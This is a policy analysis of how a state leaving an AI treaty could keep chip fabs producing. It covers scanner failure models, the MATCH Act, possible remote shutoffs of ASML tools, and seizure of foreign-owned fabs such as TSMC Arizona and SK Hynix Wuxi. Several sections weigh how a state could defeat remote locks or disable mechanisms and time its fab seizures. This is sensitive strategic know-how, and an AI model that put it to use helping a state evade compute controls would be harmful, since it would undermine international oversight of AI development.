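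Mikron's survival shows that a fab can run for years without official service, but Mikron's finest process is 90 nm. Overlay limits are roughly a quarter to a third of the smallest feature, so its layers can be misaligned by 20 nm or more, about ten times the limit at 7 nm. Traders in other countries can also buy parts for its older machines on a large second-hand market. No comparable market exists for current immersion scanners.

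Russia has tried to obtain knowledge as well as parts. In 2025 a Dutch court jailed a former ASML engineer for passing chipmaking documents to Russia. Such documents help with repairs, but they wouldn't have given Russia a 7 nm process.

The cases suggest that established fabs cope with losing service much better than new ones, and that etching and deposition tools can keep running for years after their makers leave. No advanced fab has had to run immersion scanners without ASML, so how long SMIC's would last is still a guess.

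### A model of failing scanners

A simple model can at least show which assumptions matter. Suppose a fab begins with m₀ working scanners. Each month a fraction f of them fail in a way that only a vendor's part can fix. The fab has B spare parts, which it uses up first. After that it takes parts from broken machines, and each scanner it strips saves k others. The spare parts last for

tₛ = B / (f × m₀)

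months, and the number of working scanners after that is

m = m₀ × e^(−f × (t − tₛ) / (1 + k))

where t is the number of months since the vendor left.

The fab in the earlier example starts 5,000 wafers a month, so at 100 passes per wafer it needs 500,000 passes a month. A scanner can make 200,000 a month in theory and perhaps half that in practice, so five scanners would be enough. If the fab had 20 scanners, it could print about 20,000 wafers a month, close to Nikkei's figure for the whole of China.

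The table gives the month in which the fab would fall below five working scanners. It assumes that any stock of spares holds 12 parts and that each scanner stripped for parts saves one other. Toolmakers seldom publish failure rates, so the rates used here are invented.

| Scanners failing each month | No parts | 12 spare parts | 12 spare parts and stripped machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 28 | 40 | 67 |
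| 10 percent | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| 25 percent | 6 | 8 | 13 |

The bottom row roughly matches the one-year claim. With 25 percent failing each month and no parts, only one of the 20 scanners would still work after a year.

In the worked example, a phone-chip line finishes the last wafers for its cluster after nine months. If the vendor left on the day of the decision and the fab kept to 5,000 wafers a month, it would run short of scanners before then in only two of the nine cases, both with the highest failure rate. A fab that already made AI chips needs only two months of output and would not run short in any of the nine cases.

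Even those two failures are avoidable. The fab has far more scanners than it needs at first, so it could print the wafers faster while most of them still work. With no parts at all, its scanners could print

m₀ × c / f

wafers before the last one failed, where c is the number of wafers that one scanner can print in a month, here 1,000. At a failure rate of 25 percent, that is 80,000 wafers. A phone-chip line that spent its first three months on masks and requalification would still have enough printing left for about 38,000. The cluster needs about 10,000.

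The result changes for a cluster of a million accelerators, which would need about 102,000 wafers. At the 25 percent rate, the fab could never finish them without parts or more scanners. At 10 percent, it could print 200,000 wafers before its scanners ran out. Losing servicing therefore limits the total a state can build more than it delays the first cluster. China's memory shortage would slow a cluster of a million anyway, but its scanners would matter more if it solved that shortage.

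The model treats a scanner as either working or broken. To account for drift, it would also have to lower yield as working scanners lose alignment. If poor alignment cut yield by a third throughout, the phone-chip line would need about 15,000 wafers for its cluster instead of 10,000, still well within the 38,000. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times put current yields from advanced DUV processes at about 40 percent, the same as in the worked example, so drift would reduce a yield that is already low.

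### Spare machines and rare ones

China could keep its scanners running much longer than a fab with 12 spare parts could. Most of its immersion scanners are not on advanced lines, and the government could strip those for parts, along with any machines still in their crates. IO+ reports that YMTC and the memory maker CXMT have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. One unused scanner could supply dozens of different parts.

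Stripping other machines for spares works best for parts that fail at random. Laser chambers wear out on a schedule, so one taken from another busy scanner may be nearly as worn as the one it replaces. For parts like these, the fab needs a stockpile or a Chinese supplier. Parts from older scanners may also not fit newer ones.

A fab may run out of some other kind of working tool before it runs out of scanners. It has hundreds of tools, but it may own only one or two of some kinds, such as a particular measuring instrument. Suppose a fab has 20 kinds of tool with two machines of each, every machine has a 5 percent chance of failing each month, and nobody can repair any of them. After nine months, there is a 14 percent chance that both machines of any given kind have failed, and a 95 percent chance that at least one kind has no working machines left.

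That is a stronger argument for an early stoppage than the scanners alone provide, since a wafer has to pass through every step. But it also assumes that nobody makes any repairs, and SMIC has apparently kept its American measuring tools going since 2022. It could also borrow machines from other fabs, or skip some measurements and accept more bad dies. To estimate how long a declared fab could last, inspectors would learn more from an inventory of its rare tools and their spare parts than from a count of its scanners.

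Reliance on EUV would make the problem worse for Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. Those states have fewer spare EUV machines than China has spare DUV ones, and no large domestic industry has prepared to maintain them without ASML. Their fabs could move some layers back to immersion tools, but this would require new masks and process changes. If ASML's home government opposed the withdrawal, the most advanced lines at the world's best fab might be harder to keep running than SMIC's.

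### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would be the first serious attempt to remove all foreign service from China's advanced fabs. American companies already face such restrictions, and the bill aims to make the Netherlands and Japan impose them too. It was introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. A Senate version was introduced on 13 April.

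The Senate text would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls, and officials could extend that deadline once by up to 90 days. If an ally refused, its companies would need an American licence to service equipment in the covered Chinese fabs, and US policy would be to deny those licences. The House committee's version also requires a licence, but it allows 240 days plus an extension of up to 60, and it would expire after five years.

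The United States would base its authority over Dutch and Japanese machines on the American technology inside them or used to make them. Both texts cover foreign-made goods with any controlled American content. ChinaTalk was unsure whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still supply lasers for a scanner that ASML was no longer allowed to service. The House version mentions light sources, which suggests that its drafters wanted to prevent this, although the effect would depend largely on enforcement.

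IO+ reports that the Dutch government rejected the bill in November, calling its reach beyond American territory unacceptable. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full service ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. In 1982, according to ChinaTalk, the United States tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. Allies might cooperate more readily against a state that had just left an AI treaty, but they would need to act quickly.

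In early December 2026 the MATCH Act came close to passing as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include it, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet published or passed the final defence act, so the bill was not yet law.

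Negotiators had also softened the servicing terms. Eastland reports that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The effect of this change depends on how often officials grant permission.

A strict ban now could weaken a future treaty. Chinese fabs would have months to stockpile parts before it took effect, and then years to learn to manage without ASML. If they succeeded, the loss of servicing would no longer slow a breakout. A licence system that let ASML continue its work under supervision would keep the fabs dependent on it, and governments could still revoke the licences if China announced its withdrawal from the treaty. In the meantime, though, ASML would be helping China make advanced chips, which the bill's supporters want to prevent.

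## Could vendors disable the lithography tools remotely?

ASML can reportedly disable its EUV tools remotely, but no public evidence shows that it can do the same to the immersion DUV tools in China. Estimates of how fast China could break out should therefore not assume a remote shutdown. Without one, a scanner may run for years before it fails for lack of parts.

### The 2024 report

The claim that vendors could disable the tools remotely dates from 21 May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cited unnamed people who said both ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two of them said American officials had privately raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said ASML had reassured officials at a meeting with the Dutch government that it could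 disable the machines remotely.

The full article, which the South African news site TechCentral republished, says the remote shutoff applies to ASML's EUV tools. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment. The article links the shutoff to ASML's regular servicing and updates, but it doesn't explain how the shutoff works, whether anyone has tested it or how long it would last. The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) said ASML could "brick" the machines, which suggests permanent damage, but Bloomberg's sources described only a shutoff.

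Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that a military invasion would leave his company's factory "non-operable". He could have meant a remote off switch, but he could equally have meant the loss of foreign supplies or a decision by TSMC to shut its own fabs.

Later statements add little. Two days after the report, Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told a lawmaker that remote shutdown "can be done", according to Bloomberg News' *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). But Wu was talking about any machine with an online connection, and he cited no test or agreement.

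In 2026, ASML gave more detail about its abilities while trying to convince Washington that no EUV tool had reached China. Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, describes a company document in which ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use and said it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" among them. This is evidence that ASML monitors its EUV tools closely, but it doesn't show that ASML can stop them, because a connection that sends readings from a machine may not accept commands.

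China's chipmakers rely on immersion DUV tools, as Fedasiuk and Torres explain, so the reported switch would not work on their scanners. ASML may have some similar power over DUV tools, but Bloomberg didn't report any. The chip historian Chris Miller said in Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says* (2024) that many companies already had some ability to track their equipment and that governments might soon require it. A vendor could use such tracking to locate a tool, but not to stop it.

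The Taiwan scenario also differs from a breakout because TSMC's engineers would presumably not help an invader restart the machines, whereas after a treaty withdrawal the fab's own engineers would be trying to restart them. According to TechCentral, some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves and have access to their machines' systems, so the fab's engineers would start with some knowledge of the machines.

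### Stop commands, expiring permissions and the end of support

People use the term "kill switch" for different arrangements. The simplest is a stop command, a signal from the vendor that stops the tool from printing. It could work within minutes, but only if the tool is still connected when the vendor sends it. The tool keeps running for as long as the vendor or its government hesitates.

With an expiring authorisation, the tool prints only while it holds a valid permission, such as a digitally signed file that lasts a month, and stops if nobody renews it. Cutting the network connection would not prevent this, because the tool does not need a signal to stop. The yearly keys for Synopsys's design software work roughly this way, but no public source says that ASML's scanners do.

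Ending support is much weaker than disabling a tool remotely. After the vendor withdraws its engineers, parts and updates, the tool keeps printing until ordinary wear or drift stops it.

| | What the tool needs | What the vendor does | What its government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | A live connection and software that obeys the signal | Sends the command | Orders or permits it, perhaps under a new law |
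| Expiring authorisation | A reliable clock and a check that the owner cannot easily remove | Stops issuing renewals | Refuses a licence for the renewal |
| End of support | Nothing special | Withdraws staff, parts and updates | Refuses licences for parts and servicing |

An owner might defeat either of the first two methods by isolating or modifying the tool. It is not publicly known how long that would take on a modern scanner or how well the scanner would print afterwards.

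A vendor's ability to stop a breakout depends heavily on how long each authorisation lasts. In the earlier worked example, a phone-chip line finishes the last wafers for its cluster after nine months. With year-long authorisations, the state could break out the day after a renewal and print every wafer it needed. If authorisations lasted a month and the vendor immediately stopped renewing them, the scanners would stop within a month, while the fab was still running test wafers.

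Even an instant shutdown would come too late to prevent the fastest breakout. In the same example, a fab that already makes AI chips ships enough processors for 49,000 accelerators a month, and packaging and testing take two months. If the packaging and testing lines are full, they hold processors for about 98,000 accelerators, which need no more lithography. Wafers that have passed their last exposure would easily supply the other 2,000 needed for a 100,000-accelerator cluster. Stopping the scanners would therefore barely delay the first cluster, though it would prevent the state from building a second.

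Short permissions could also hurt customers who obey the rules, because a failed renewal, whether from a software fault or a trade dispute, would stop their fabs. China would be very unlikely to accept such a system on scanners it already owns unless the treaty offered something valuable in return.

### Stolen tractors and locked trains

A case from farming offers some evidence of what happens when machines are locked remotely. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it ended up in Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away. According to CNN's local source, the people who received the combine harvesters couldn't start them because someone had locked them remotely. The source said they were looking for help to get around the lock, and that the machines would still be worth money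 as spare parts.

The stolen harvesters show that a remote lock can work on expensive equipment in hostile hands. But the thieves apparently did not expect the lock, and they had neither the dealer's technicians nor months to prepare. The people who locked the harvesters also had little to lose, since the thieves were not customers. A state planning a breakout would have engineers who know the machines, and it would have time to prepare because it would choose the date.

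The second case comes from Poland, where several trains made by Newag would not start after an independent workshop serviced them. The workshop hired security researchers, who said publicly in December 2023 that they had found software that locked trains under certain conditions, such as a long stay at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied responsibility and took legal action against the researchers.

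Whoever wrote the code, the trains locked without an outside command, so disconnecting them would not have prevented it. Yet a small team got them running again within months without the maker's help. This weakens the case that a lock on a scanner would hold for years. However, a scanner would be much harder to recover, because it has to align chip layers precisely after someone has altered its software, while a train only has to move safely.

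### Would the threat deter a withdrawal?

A remote switch deters a state only if the state thinks that the switch works and that somebody will use it. In a hypothetical case, a state that saw an 80 percent chance that the switch works and a 50 percent chance that somebody would use it would see a 40 percent risk of losing its scanners. Even a technically good switch therefore deters little if the state expects the vendor's government to hesitate.

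The switch would also have to disable most of the tools. In the earlier model, a fab with 20 scanners needs only five to supply the first cluster. If the switch had an 80 percent chance of stopping each scanner independently, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least five survived. In practice, the scanners would probably be more likely to survive or fail together, because a method that saved one would usually save others of the same model.

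Demonstrating a remote switch would make the threat more believable but would let the tool owner's engineers study how it works. At the moment, little is public about whether such a switch exists. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government does not discuss individual companies in public (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). Saying little makes any switch harder to defeat. It may also deter a cautious state slightly, since China, for example, cannot rule out a switch in its DUV tools, but a determined state could persuade itself that there is none.

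Using the switch would be expensive. IO+ reports that a ban on selling and servicing tools in China could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, and customers elsewhere would wonder whether ASML might one day stop their fabs too. China could also retaliate. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants after the Dutch government took control of the company, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, in September 2025. Carmakers in Europe and Japan soon ran into serious trouble. Governments might accept far greater losses to stop a dangerous training run, but a state considering withdrawal could bet that they wouldn't.

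A switch also loses most of its threat once someone uses it, because a state whose scanners have all stopped has nothing more to fear from it and a strong reason to repair them. The vendor could keep some pressure on by stopping only a few tools and offering to restart them if the state returned to the treaty, but that would also warn the owner to isolate the rest. Expiring authorisations have less of this problem, because the vendor can restore a permission as easily as it can withhold one.

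The threat of a remote shutdown has side effects before anyone carries it out. OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC*, a page that collects news about AI risks, lists several Chinese headlines from the days after the 2024 report, including one on the portal Sohu that urged early preparation. Chinese fabs were later upgrading parts of their installed ASML scanners through unofficial channels, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarised. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion tool since September 2025, initially for 28 nm chips, according to the trade publication Capacity.

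Export controls had already given China strong reasons to modify its scanners and build its own before the 2024 report, so the report doesn't explain all of this. Confirmation that DUV tools have a remote off switch would add to those reasons and make the funding and engineering work more urgent.

If the state isolated the tools early, the fab would lose the vendor's remote diagnosis and updates while it was still entitled to them. The vendor would also notice if it monitored DUV tools as ASML says it monitors EUV tools, and other governments might get some warning. The state would lose almost nothing by waiting until just before it gave notice of withdrawal and then disconnecting every scanner at once. A stop command would probably achieve very little against a state that prepared this well.

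### Who would decide?

ASML has indicated that it does not want to make such decisions. In a written reply to the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur, ASML (2025) said that governments are responsible for national security and use export licences to decide which customers may receive which systems. It added that a supplier cannot judge for itself whether a Chinese chipmaker should fall under export controls.

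The Dutch government has legal means to end vendor support. The trade minister at the time, Klever (2024), told parliament in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* that Dutch controls cover restricted lithography tools and the parts, software and technology for them. A renewal file for an expiring authorisation would probably count as software, so the government could refuse a licence for it. It is much less clear that export law would let ministers order ASML to stop a machine that a customer already owns. If they wanted that power during a breakout, they would need to settle the question beforehand.

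They might still hesitate. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* relayed a 2024 report that the Netherlands would let certain servicing licences lapse at the end of that year, and warned that SMIC could lose its 7 nm production. Two years later ASML was still maintaining scanners in China. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, says the Dutch government judges each licence application on its merits and treats all countries alike. That is sensible for ordinary trade, but it would be slow in a crisis unless the government had decided in advance how it would respond to a treaty withdrawal.

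The United States might press the Dutch to act, but the Dutch have already resisted such pressure over the MATCH Act. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has also said that Europe should "decide for itself what it wants" (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*).

A treaty body could make the decision instead of the Dutch. Scher and Thiergart describe shared export controls on AI chips that would in effect require a licence from an international authority, and a treaty could require the same for scanner renewals. If five members held keys and each renewal needed three, any three members could stop the scanners by refusing. Members who could not decide would count as refusing. If stopping the scanners instead required a command, indecision would leave them running. But a state might not join a treaty under which other members could halt its fabs by failing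 to agree. Proposals for mutual switches on AI chips raise a similar difficulty.

The other members would also want to know whether a shutdown had worked. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has closed. It would be harder to confirm from outside that the scanners had stopped, because the fab's air filters, cooling and other machines could keep running.

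This assumes that the vendor's government opposes the withdrawal. If the Netherlands left the treaty, or backed an ally that did, it could order ASML to keep every tool running. A treaty body could then stop the tools only if it controlled the renewals and the Dutch could not issue their own.

The United States would be an awkward target for remote disabling even if the Dutch opposed it. Intel makes some of its processors in Oregon with ASML's newest EUV machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). SemiAnalysis notes that ASML also relies on Cymer's engineers in San Diego for its light sources. An American government that had left the treaty could order Cymer's staff to support Intel's scanners and to stop supplying the Netherlands. ASML might be able to disable the machines in Oregon, but it would then struggle to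 build new ones for anyone else.

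## What would happen to foreign-owned fabs?

An American government that left the treaty could turn to Intel for chips, but some of the most advanced chip lines in the country belong to TSMC, whose managers report to headquarters in Taiwan. China is in a similar position with the fabs that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run there. A host government could take over any of these fabs in a day, but the parent company could then withhold the engineers, materials and technical help that the fab relies on. Seizure would probably do little for a first Chinese cluster, because the foreign fabs in China don't make the chips it would need. In the United States, seized fabs could supply the processors almost at once.

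### Which fabs could make AI chips?

| Fab | What it makes | What it could add to a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND flash, over 200 layers on newer lines | Tools and spare parts |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND flash, up to about 190 layers | Tools and spare parts |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM, 10 nm class | Memory dies, immersion scanners |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Logic, 16 nm and 28 nm | Weak accelerators that need a lot of memory |
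| TSMC, Arizona | Logic, 4 nm | Processors for leading AI accelerators |
| Samsung, Texas | Logic, 14 nm and older in Austin; a 2 nm fab in Taylor | Advanced processors once Taylor is in full production |

The Wuxi plant is more relevant than a NAND flash plant because it makes DRAM, the memory used in HBM, and accelerators can't use NAND flash in place of HBM. South China Morning Post's *Chip maker SK Hynix to complete plant construction* reported in 2023 that the plant made about half of SK Hynix's DRAM and 15 percent of the world's. But the step China finds difficult is stacking DRAM into HBM, which SK Hynix does in South Korea.

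Wuxi's DRAM lines also lack EUV tools. SK Hynix wanted to install some, but American officials objected, according to The Straits Times' *US-China tech war clouds SK Hynix's plans for big chip plant*. South Korean newspapers later described a workaround of shipping wafers from Wuxi to South Korea for the EUV step and then back. A seizure would end that arrangement and leave the state with Wuxi's older types of memory.

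The plant's scanners might be more useful than the memory it makes. If it processes 150,000 wafers a month, each wafer needs 25 immersion exposures, and a working scanner makes 100,000 exposures a month, Wuxi would have about 38 scanners. These inputs are guesses, but even half that number would be nearly four times the five scanners needed for a first cluster in the earlier example. They would add to the 343 that Brown and Khan counted, which covers only Chinese-owned fabs. Moving them to a logic fab would take months, so at first they would serve mainly as a source of parts.

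American controls keep TSMC's Nanjing fab at 16 nm and above, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. Those limits don't rule out AI chips, since Nvidia's V100, the leading training accelerator of 2017, was made on a refined version of TSMC's 16 nm process. An H100 does about eight times as much arithmetic as a V100, so a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would take 800,000 V100-class chips. If 60 chips fit on a wafer and three in four worked, the cluster would need fewer than 18,000 wafers, which is less than a month's output at the 20,000 wafers a month TSMC originally planned for Nanjing.

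Nanjing's processors would need too much memory. Each V100 carries four HBM stacks, so the cluster would need 3.2 million, compared with about 1.3 million for a cluster of 167,000 Ascend 910Cs. The V100's stacks are an older, simpler type, but China would struggle to make even those in such numbers. Using Nanjing's processors would make sense only if China had spare memory and too few 7 nm wafers, which is the reverse of its present position.

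TSMC's Arizona fab is the strongest candidate on the list. It began making 4 nm chips in volume around the end of 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI processors from the site. The analyst Paul Triolo expected Arizona to have only a small, single-digit percentage of TSMC's capacity (Hunter 2023, *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions*). Even so, at 20,000 wafers a month, TSMC's first plan for the site, the fab could print the nearly 7,000 wafers needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents in about ten days.

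The United States would have more trouble finishing the accelerators. TSMC had to send the first Blackwell wafers to Taiwan for packaging. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, but engineers would have to adapt Nvidia's design to them, which might take several months to a year.

### What would the state gain and lose?

The state would gain a working building with clean air, power and ultrapure water, along with the tools and any wafers on the line. Most of the local staff would probably stay, since their homes and families are nearby. The settings for each step, called recipes, are stored on the tools and the fab's own computers, and the masks for current products are usually on site.

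The parent company mainly keeps the ability to change the manufacturing process, because its specialists know why a recipe has a particular setting and what to adjust when yield drops. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and copies them to fabs abroad, so the staff in Nanjing or Arizona have less practice at solving the hardest problems. A seized fab would therefore do best to keep making the same product. Arizona already makes AI processors, but Nanjing would need a new accelerator design and masks. Chinese companies such as Cambricon have designed AI chips for TSMC's 16 nm process, so reusing an old design might save some of that work.

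Engineers sent by the parent company are likely to leave if the host country seizes a fab. The Diplomat (2020) argued that foreign employees would be unlikely to stay by choice under a Chinese occupation of Taiwan, and that forcing them to stay would be politically damaging. TSMC staffed its Arizona fab partly with engineers from Taiwan, so the United States would face a similar loss if it seized that fab.

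Losing customers would matter less, because a government that wants accelerators doesn't need the Nanjing fab's usual buyers, though carmakers and others would lose their supply. The government would miss the customers' engineers, who know how to test the chips, more than their payments.

Foreign ownership also makes it harder to prepare for a breakout. A state can tell its own chipmakers to stockpile photoresist and spare parts before a withdrawal, but it can't quietly tell a purchasing department that reports to a parent company in Seoul or Taiwan to do the same. If the treaty required several months' notice, the parent company could use that time to bring its engineers home, let supplies run down and erase process recipes. The state could prevent this by seizing the fab before giving notice, but that would give other governments an early and very clear warning.

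### Was TSMC's chairman right?

Mark Liu, TSMC's former chairman, made the best-known claim that seizure would fail when he told CNN (2022) that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable". His reason was that the factory depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis, and he didn't mention a remote off switch.

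Several experts agree with him. In Hunter's article, the chip historian Chris Miller says it would be extraordinarily difficult to keep Taiwan's fabs running without imported goods and maintenance. Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's security chief, said TSMC could not continue production without foreign components and equipment such as ASML's, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Washington could make captured fabs useless just by barring American companies from supporting them.

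None of them says how long this would take, and a breakout depends on the timing. "Non-operable" could mean that a fab stops within weeks or falls behind its competitors over several years. As a rough industry figure, a fab holds enough chemicals and common parts for one to three months. If the Arizona fab can print the processors for a first cluster in ten days, the state would still get its cluster even if Liu is right about the fab's future.

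Liu was also describing a war, which would bring damage and a blockade and drive staff away. A government that seizes a fab in peacetime still has electricity, open ports and most of the workforce. Liu had an obvious reason to stress the danger, because he hoped to discourage an invasion. SMIC and YMTC kept producing after American engineers left in 2022, although ASML and Tokyo Electron were still helping them.

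The military scholar Jared McKinney argues the opposite, according to The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant*. He thinks captured EUV machines could help China develop its own chipmaking, and that Taiwan should destroy its fabs first. His concern is long-term, because engineers would need years to learn from the machines. Liu conceded something similar in the same interview. When CNN's presenter asked why nobody else could make TSMC's 7 nm chips, he said they could, "just a few years later".

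### The Nexperia dispute

The peacetime dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments over the chipmaker Nexperia, which began in September 2025, is the closest real test of what happens when a factory loses its parent company. Nexperia, a Dutch company that grew out of Philips, makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

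Nexperia makes its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester. Its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packages and tests the chips. The head of the Chinese unit told Yicai Global that about 70 percent of shipments came from Dongguan before the dispute (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government ordered Nexperia not to change its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. The government wanted to stop the company from shifting operations to China (Evertiq, *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership*, 2026). In October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. It also put the voting rights of Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, under independent administration, so Wingtech still owned the company but no longer controlled it.

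Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. China began allowing some shipments in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the court's measures stayed in force.

By then Nexperia had split. *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that in October five Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from the Dutch headquarters, which accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. Headquarters also accused local managers of misusing the company seals, which Chinese companies use to authorise contracts, and then stopped sending wafers. The split left the Chinese side with too few wafers for its packaging plant and the European side with wafers but without its largest packaging plant.

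Nexperia China began looking for replacement wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Evertiq reported that by March 2026 the company had announced it was making its own chips on 12-inch wafers. Its head gave Yicai Global a slower timetable. He said the company brought in the new wafer platform at the end of the first quarter and reached risk production, an early stage before full volume, in July and August. By his account, early production with the new wafers began nine or ten months after the cut-off. He expected the three main product lines to have a complete Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026.

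Wingtech's accounts are a poor guide to how badly the factories were affected. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that revenue fell by 94 percent in the first half of 2026. The fall was probably due more to Wingtech losing control of Nexperia's foreign business than to lost output in Dongguan.

The courts have settled very little. The Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation of Nexperia's management in February 2026. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, and in August it announced that the court had frozen Nexperia's shares in the five Chinese subsidiaries. The freeze lasts until August 2029.

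Nexperia is itself claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and three others that it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). In November the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

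The most useful lesson for a breakout is that physical location mattered more than ownership. The Dutch side won in its own courts but still couldn't direct the plant in Dongguan. A withdrawing state might not have to formally seize a foreign fab if the local managers were willing to take the state's orders. A treaty that placed fabs in third countries would give this advantage to the host countries instead of the withdrawing state.

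The nine or ten months are harder to apply to an advanced fab. Nexperia's parts are far simpler than a processor, and Chinese foundries already knew how to make similar ones. An advanced fab that lost TSMC's help would have no comparable choice of suppliers, so replacing what it lost would take longer. But Dongguan lost its main raw material once its stock of wafers ran down, whereas a seized fab prints its own wafers and could keep doing so until it ran short of chemicals or parts. Nexperia's case is therefore better evidence of how long a state would need to rebuild a supply chain than of how soon a seized fab would stop.

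### Licences for foreign fabs in China

The foreign fabs in China also need American permission for much of their equipment. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools in October 2022, it gave these fabs a one-year exemption. It later made this a standing permission called validated end-user status, which let suppliers send approved items without applying for a licence each time.

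The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), a US Commerce Department rule, ended validated end-user status for Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel's former unit in Dalian on 31 December 2025. The bureau expected the rule to add 1,000 licence applications a year. TSMC's Nanjing fab lost its status at the same time.

Annual licences have replaced the old status. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs for 2026 shortly before it expired, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* (2025), and TSMC received one for Nanjing. The licences cover specified equipment and technology in set quantities, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *路透：美国对华出口限制令SK海力士纽约建厂计划受阻* (2026). The Commerce Department has also said it won't license tools to expand or upgrade fabs in China.

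A dispute over SK Hynix's plant in Dalian shows how detailed these licensing decisions can be. The company wants to put American tools into an empty cleanroom there, and argues that this isn't an expansion because it built the room in 2023, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). By early November, after nearly ten meetings with the company since late August, the Commerce Department had neither approved the request nor formally refused it. They were also negotiating a separate licence for the equipment needed to maintain the plant in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

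If China left an AI treaty, the American government could stop this supply by refusing the next licence, or sooner by revoking the current one. The set quantities would also help, because they limit how many parts a fab can accumulate and let the government estimate what is inside the fab. A treaty body could ask for the same information.

Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, even as access to Western tools becomes less predictable, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang 2026). If they are buying early because they fear that licences will later be refused, this uncertainty is adding to the equipment that China could seize.

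Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is placing heavy burdens on companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. He notes that Chinese state media used the Dalian dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. If China seized SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi or Samsung's in Xi'an, it would undermine that effort and give Seoul a strong reason to join an embargo. Since both companies make HBM, China could lose more memory through the embargo than it gained from the seized plants.

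### Would the law slow a seizure?

Under international law, a state can generally expropriate foreign property if it acts for a public purpose, doesn't discriminate, follows due process and pays compensation. Investment treaties usually repeat these conditions and let the owner bring a claim before an international tribunal. China has such a treaty with South Korea.

These claims take far longer than a breakout. Shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company that the state broke up, began arbitration in 2005, won about $50 billion in 2014 and were still trying to collect it in 2025. Almost a year after the Dutch intervention, Wingtech had said only that it might bring a treaty claim. Tribunals also normally award money, and the sums are small for a government in this position. SK Hynix agreed to pay $9 billion for the Dalian plant and Intel's storage business, less than Chinese fabs spent on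 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 2025.

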